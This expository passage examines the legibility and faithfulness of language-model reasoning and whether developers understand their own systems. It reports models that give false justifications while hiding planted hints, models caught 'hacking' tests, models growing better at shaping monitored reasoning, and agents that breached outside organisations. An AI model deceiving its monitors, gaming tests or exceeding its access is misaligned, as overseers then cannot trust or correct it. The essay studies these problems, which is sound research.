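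3. They compare the checker's score for each solution with the average for the solver's attempts at that problem. A solution that scores 0.8 above average earns a reward of 0.8 if it is right or wrong as its role requires, and −0.8 if it isn't. Any solution that does not beat the average gets −1.
4. They add some of the new solutions to the checker's training material and begin again.

Over the rounds of training, the checker became harder to fool and the helpful solver became more accurate. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. They found it harder to spot the errors in later sneaky solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The researchers were surprised that the effects transferred to people, since only a small model had checked solutions during training.

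The helpful solver was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in making solutions legible a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem in its own way and a second model rewrite the solution for readers.

That would be an excellent way to get checkable answers, but the rewritten solution might not show how the first model found its answer. A Lean proof has the same limitation. Kirchner and colleagues accept this because they define legibility as a reader's ability to verify a solution, however the model reasoned. Their training also depended on problems with known answers, and the bank has no such answers for the applicants it refuses.

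### Planting hints

The best-known test of faithfulness resembles the officer's experiment with the postcode. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

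Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure Anthropic found for it. Young's more explicit hints and looser standard for acknowledging a hint may partly explain the gap, and the model may also have changed between the tests.

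The result also depends on how the texts are judged. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
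|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A text that mentions the professor and then gives another reason for the answer passes the word search but may fail with the stricter judge. Models therefore appear very open about professors when measured by the word search, but appear to hide the professors' influence nearly half the time when measured by the judge.

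Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The test can be unfair to models, partly because some of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose any extra sentence would change a model's answer to 6% of the questions. With three other options to switch to, about a third of these changes would land on the hinted option by chance, or 2% of all questions. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 20% of questions, one in ten of those switches is unrelated to the hint, so the model has no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and by asking open-ended questions, where a chance match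 is much less likely.

A hint can also shape the steps a model writes without being mentioned in them. Exame describes work by Zaman and Srivastava that applied other measures of faithfulness to texts that had failed for not mentioning the hint. For some models, more than half of these texts passed. They may have reported the steps that led to the answer but left out the hint that prompted those steps. Such an omission is less serious than inventing a reason.

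### Why the text is useful, and how that could change

A model's written reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers from rival companies, universities and other institutes, gives two reasons to expect this.

Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model works on a token. To carry a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write it down and read it again. If each layer could do one step of reasoning, a model with 60 layers could do at most 60 steps in a row without writing. A problem with 200 successive steps would force it to write at least three intermediate results. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't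 need to. Researchers have caught models cheating on tests after finding lines such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

The first reason guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. People can read it because models learn from human writing and mostly use words in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could end this:

- More training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift away from readable English, as happened to OpenAI's mathematics solver.
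- Developers could train the text itself to look short, tidy or harmless, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less well.
- Training final answers to please people could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning.
- New designs could let models reason at length in numbers, without writing anything.

They therefore want developers to measure how informative the text is and publish the results in system cards, but they make no recommendation on showing the text itself to users. Users would notice problems, but their complaints would also pressure companies to make the text look better. Nguyen's worry about experts applies here, because publishing the reasoning could make it less honest.

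### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows the recommendation to publish, and the results are worse than the previous model's. In each test, Astra does a task and a second model answers a yes-or-no question about how Astra did it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. OpenAI multiplies the share of cases where the second model correctly answers "yes" by the share where it correctly answers "no", each taken out of the cases where that answer is true. A model that gets 80% of the first group and 90% of the second right scores 0.72, while one that always answers "yes" scores zero.

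Readers of Astra's chain of thought scored lower on average than readers of GPT-5.6 Sol's at most text lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's reasoning being shorter, less informative and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra writes more, most of the gap disappears. The gap remains in two tests where a planted change shifts Astra's answers but the written reasoning includes only reasons that appear unrelated to the change, as in the postcode example. In the one that uses health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledge the change more often than Sol's.

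OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that the models of March 2026 were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, but Astra is much better at it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading what they write.

The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their text, partly because better basic training lets them reason more without writing. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

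### Evidence about the system, or one more output

Korbak and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning as evidence. A developer who reads "Let's hack" in it has learned something important, even without a full account of how the model works, just as a doctor learns from a patient's description of a pain whose cause the patient doesn't know.

A sceptic can reply that the written reasoning is one more output to explain. The same weights produce it, one token at a time, so someone who asks why the model approved the loan must now also ask why it wrote that two missed payments are not many. The objection that surrogate explanations are rationalisations then seems to apply here too.

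*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives the sceptic some support. In its experiments, language models tuned compilers, which turn code into runnable programs, and the settings used to train other models. The models' actions often succeeded despite wrong explanations when they could observe little of what determined the result, but when they could observe more, their explanations were often right and their actions failed. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have used coherence to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The experiments cover only two technical tasks, and they test whether a model explains the world correctly. A model could report its own reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about the world.

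Plausible written reasoning can mislead a reader. Exame describes a British simulation in which a model that checked Astra's actions missed more violations when it could also read Astra's reasoning. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped to find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

The sceptic's comparison with surrogates is not quite right. Unlike a surrogate, which comes after the decision and cannot have influenced it, a chain of thought comes before the answer and the model uses it as input, so the text can be part of the cause. But the text can help cause the answer and still omit an earlier cause. The new postcode may have led the model to write that two missed payments are not many, which may then have led to the approval. Deleting that sentence might well reverse the decision, but the officer who deleted it still would not have learned about the postcode.

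How much a model's written reasoning shows about how it works depends on the task. In a long calculation, the model has to use some of what it writes to reach the answer, so people can learn a lot from the text. A model can probably judge a short loan file without writing anything, so its written reasoning may not affect the decision. Many of the decisions that the public most wants explained are like the loan decision.

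### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have found that people often misreport the causes of their behavior. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost pair and 12% the leftmost. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

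Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles a planted-hint test. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. If they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Many soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them reported that his hint had helped.

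Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often just judge what would plausibly have caused it. In several studies, outsiders who had only heard the situation described named much the same causes as the participants did. A language model is trained on many such explanations, so it could easily produce a plausible one whether or not it is true.

The comparison with the shoppers is limited because they explained their choices afterwards. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts much more accurately if they think aloud during a task and don't try to explain themselves. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, while a model's reply to "why did you say that?" is more like a shopper's explanation. But thinking aloud can't reveal an influence that the person never noticed, such as the position of the stockings.

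### A test that could decide

Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders suggest a way to find out whether a chain of thought carries information about the model that wrote it.

1. Researchers collect several hundred decisions by the bank's language model, with its chains of thought.
2. They show each file and decision to a different model, which writes an equally long justification.
3. Readers see the file and the decision, along with either the original text, the substitute or no text at all. They predict what the bank's model would decide if one fact in the file changed. Some of the changed facts do not appear in either text.
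4. The researchers run the bank's model several times on each changed file and count the correct predictions.

If readers predicted 85% of the decisions correctly with the original text and 70% with the substitute, the original would contain evidence about the model. About 120 independent predictions for each kind of text would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If both figures were 70%, the original would be no more informative than an outsider's guess, however clear it was.

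The researchers could then test whether the model uses the text in the sense people read it. They would prevent the model from writing before it answers, reverse one written step, and reword the whole text without changing its ordinary meaning. If the answers got worse without the text, changed with the reversed step and stayed the same after the rewording, readers would have good reason to take the words at face value. The researchers should report results for long calculations and quick judgements separately, since a good average could come entirely from the calculations and be of no use to the applicant.

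## Do developers know their own systems?

The company that built the bank's language model can read what the model writes, examine its weights, training records and code, and ask the people who made the choices, so it should know the system if anyone does. But each person at the company works on only a small part of it. Even before machine learning, people built models that none of them fully knew.

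### A pension model and its equations

Kemper and Kolkman quote an interview with a developer of Pensim2, the British pension model. The developer could explain how its equations apply parameters to variables, but added, "I have no idea how those parameters were developed in the first place." The developer knew only that they came from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no event.

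For example, an equation of this type might give the chance that a worker retires this year as

p = 1/(1 + e^(2 − 0.9d)),

where d is 1 if she has reached the state pension age and 0 if she hasn't. The chance is then 25% or 12%. A programmer can get this exactly right without knowing which survey the 0.9 came from. If it dates from a time when British women could claim the state pension at 60, it may be wrong for women who have to wait until 66 or later.

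One interview can't show how common such gaps are, though other Pensim2 developers also said they knew some parts better than others. The interview also doesn't show whether a colleague could have explained the parameters. If one could, the team might have known something that this developer did not.

### Which part earns the success

Sometimes no colleague has the answer either. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that complexity makes it extremely difficult or even impossible for scientists to tell how much each component of a climate model contributes to the model's successes and failures. They call this ability analytic understanding.

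O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains that scientists cannot simply judge each component of a climate model separately, because the components for clouds, oceans and so on affect one another while the model runs. Modellers also add kludges, the local fixes that Creel describes, to make the whole model work better at the time. Later components come to depend on these fixes, which are then hard to remove.

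Suppose a climate model's temperatures are 2 degrees too high. Replacing either the cloud component or the ocean component alone removes 0.5 degrees of the error, but replacing both removes all 2. Whichever component the scientists replace second therefore seems responsible for 1.5 degrees.

O'Loughlin replies that scientists often find the source of an error. When one American model ran too warm with new emissions data, its developers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the components that produce clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg accept that scientists have traced some errors. Their examples of failure come from projects that compare dozens of models from different institutions, which may be harder than diagnosing one model.

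Both sides seem partly right. In the invented example, nobody can divide the 2 degrees between clouds and ocean in a uniquely correct way. But the scientists know what each replacement does, and that is enough to repair the model.

In a review of AI in climate science, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues suggest that physics-based models have gained trust because scientists can sometimes trace their successes and failures to particular components. A neural network has no components for clouds or oceans. Its developer can compare training choices instead, but this quickly becomes expensive. If a new language model differs from the last one in ten ways, testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, training runs. At $10 million a run, roughly what IBM said its model cost to build, they would cost about $10 billion. Developers therefore experiment on smaller models and have to assume the large one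 will respond similarly.

### Can a group know what no member knows?

Suppose a clerk at the bank knows that the files from March wrongly list every nurse as part-time, and an engineer knows that the network gives part-time workers lower scores. They have never spoken, so nobody has concluded that the bank may have wrongly refused some nurses. On one view, the bank does not know this, because a group knows only what its individual members know. On another, the bank does know it, because its staff together know the facts that support the conclusion.

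In 1987, an American appeals court took something like the second view in a case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. It accepted the trial judge's instruction to the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. This principle stops companies from escaping blame by dividing up what they know, which is a reason to hold the bank responsible but doesn't prove that it knew the rules.

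Philosophers have mostly discussed the question in connection with science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors that reported the lifetime of certain particles. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig saw two ways to avoid the conclusion that nobody knew the result. Either a physicist can know it without having all the evidence, by trusting the colleagues who have the rest, or only the team as a whole knows it.

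Alexander Bird goes further in *Social Knowing* (2010). He imagines a Dr N., who publishes a discovery in an obscure field and then dies. Everyone who read the paper also dies or forgets it. Years later, another scientist finds it through an index and uses it. Bird thinks science knew the discovery all along. On his account, a society knows things through institutions that produce claims, filter out false ones and make the rest available for use, much as a person knows things through eyesight and memory.

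Jennifer Lackey objected in 2014 that this separates knowledge from action. If Dr N. had discovered that a common drug was dangerous, doctors would have kept prescribing it while the paper went unread, and it would be odd to say that the medical community knew of the danger. The objection seems right. Like the hieroglyphs that nobody could read, the discovery was knowable but not known. A developer is in the same position when its computers have logged what an agent did but no employee has read the log.

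Hardwig's case is different because the physicists combined their parts, and they could call on one another if someone challenged the result. A group can therefore know something that no member could establish alone, as long as its members can combine what they know in time to act on it.

### Records, answers and someone to join them

To know its system in this way, a developer needs records that link each version to its data, code and tests, people who can answer for each part, and someone who can combine their answers, which nobody had done for the nurses. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that a repository containing the answer is not enough without usable connections to people.

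*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test whether developers know their own systems. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains a model, and question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. At least one of them must answer adequately on each important aspect of the work, but it need not be the same person each time. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap in their understanding.

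Auditors could detect a widespread problem with few audits. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives at least a 99% chance of finding a failure, since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need to check 90 for the same chance.

Nobody has tried the proposal at a leading AI company yet, and it has two gaps. It tests whether people can connect the parts of one project, so two teams could both pass without noticing that their projects conflict. It also does not require staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. That is fair, since no company could pass otherwise, but it means that passing every audit would show that a developer's staff know how they built the model, not that they know the mechanism that training produced.

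### When a model writes the code

Until recently, it was reasonable to assume that developers knew at least that much, because people had written the code that trains the models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its main version, in May 2026 (WinBuzzer, *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code*, 2026). In January, a spokesperson had put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026), so the two figures do not establish a rise.

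A person can understand code that a model wrote, but only by taking the time to study it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spent the same total time reading code as before, each line would get an eighth as much time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck.

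Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. This may catch many bugs, but it does not by itself give any employee an understanding of the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One person's remark about bad days does not show how much the company as a whole understands.

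The most detailed figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. Developers active for at least three months wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

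The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume.

| | Before, per 100 pull requests | After, per 310 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89 | about 211 |
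| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | about 260 |

People therefore did more reviewing in total than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

He and colleagues did not measure comprehension. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully or not at all, and the developer who directed the AI may understand the change well even if nobody else looks at it. The data also don't show how well people understood one another's code before they had AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code can work for years without anyone understanding it.

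Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with traceable AI use as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without such traces. These figures also measure reviewers' attention rather than how well they understood the code.

Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide better evidence on comprehension. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They were learners, so the result may not apply to experts working on code they already know, but even experts have to learn code that a model has just written.

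### How late developers find out

A developer can understand its code and still not know what its system has just done, which Creel would call a lack of run transparency. Three incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long developers can take to find out.

| What happened | When | When the developer knew or disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August |
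| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible |
| Anthropic models breached three outside organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |

In the Australian case, the delay was at least a month and at most three. In the second case, according to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. On July 17, OpenAI could honestly have said that it knew of no attack by its agents. Anthropic's date is weaker evidence, because a company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it.

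These cases are not a fair sample. They became public because they were serious, and developers may notice most misconduct within minutes. But the sample also leaves out incidents that developers have never discovered, and the delay for those is still growing.

The delay matters most for the reliabilist, who can count only the failures that someone has already noticed. Suppose a system causes ten violations a month at a steady rate, and the developer learns of each one two months later. After two months, the developer has recorded none of the 20 violations, and after six months it has recorded 40 of 60.

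### What only the developer can find out

Developers still know a great deal that outsiders do not. They know which data they bought, filtered or left out, which training runs failed, and which internal tests they decided not to publish. They can compare versions of a model from different stages of training and often find out when an ability or a fault appeared.

Developers can also run experiments that nobody else can. The loan network's developer could train ten copies on the same records, each from different random starting weights. If the copies gave the refused applicant scores from 0.49 to 0.66, her refusal would depend partly on chance. An auditor who had every weight of the bank's copy, but not the training records and procedure, could not discover this.

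Full access helps a developer know its system in some senses more than in others. The developer is in the best position to show that the system is reliable over a tested range. It can explain some outputs by referring to the data, and its researchers have identified a few mechanisms. But its engineers still cannot check billions of operations by hand, and they cannot learn from access alone how a bank's officers will use the scores. The developer could train the ten copies to find out how much the applicant's score depends on chance, but it does not know this until it has done so.

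### What a developer could predict

One way to separate what developers know from what they could find out is to have them state their predictions in advance. O'Loughlin recommends that climate scientists state which errors they expect from a model and build a repertoire of known errors to guide later diagnoses. AI developers could do something similar before they train or release a new version.

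| Prediction | What a good record would suggest |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of loan file the new network will misjudge most often | The developer knows where its training records are thin |
| How part-time workers' scores will change if it leaves out the records from one recession | It knows how those records shaped the network |
| What will happen to training if it removes a piece of code that a model wrote | Its staff understand that code |
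| How long its staff will take to notice a violation that a test team has secretly planted | It knows how well it watches its own systems |

Testing the last prediction would also measure delay better than public incidents do, because the test team knows about every planted violation, including those nobody else finds. Chan and colleagues, whose work Bodkin and colleagues describe, have proposed a related exercise in which a company would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and see whether the company's oversight caught the attempt.

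A test of the predictions would need a baseline, since many things about a new model are easy to guess. A common scoring method penalizes each forecast by the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them occur, its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. But if outside specialists who had read only the published reports also scored 0.16, the developer's private information would not have made its forecasts more accurate.

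People can also forecast well from experience without understanding the system, like the loan officer who has seen ten thousand scores. The second and third predictions in the table are harder to make from experience alone, because they concern changes that nobody has tried. The developer should not choose all the questions, since it could pick experiments it has already run in private. Embedded evaluators could choose some of the questions, after checking the training logs for experiments already run.
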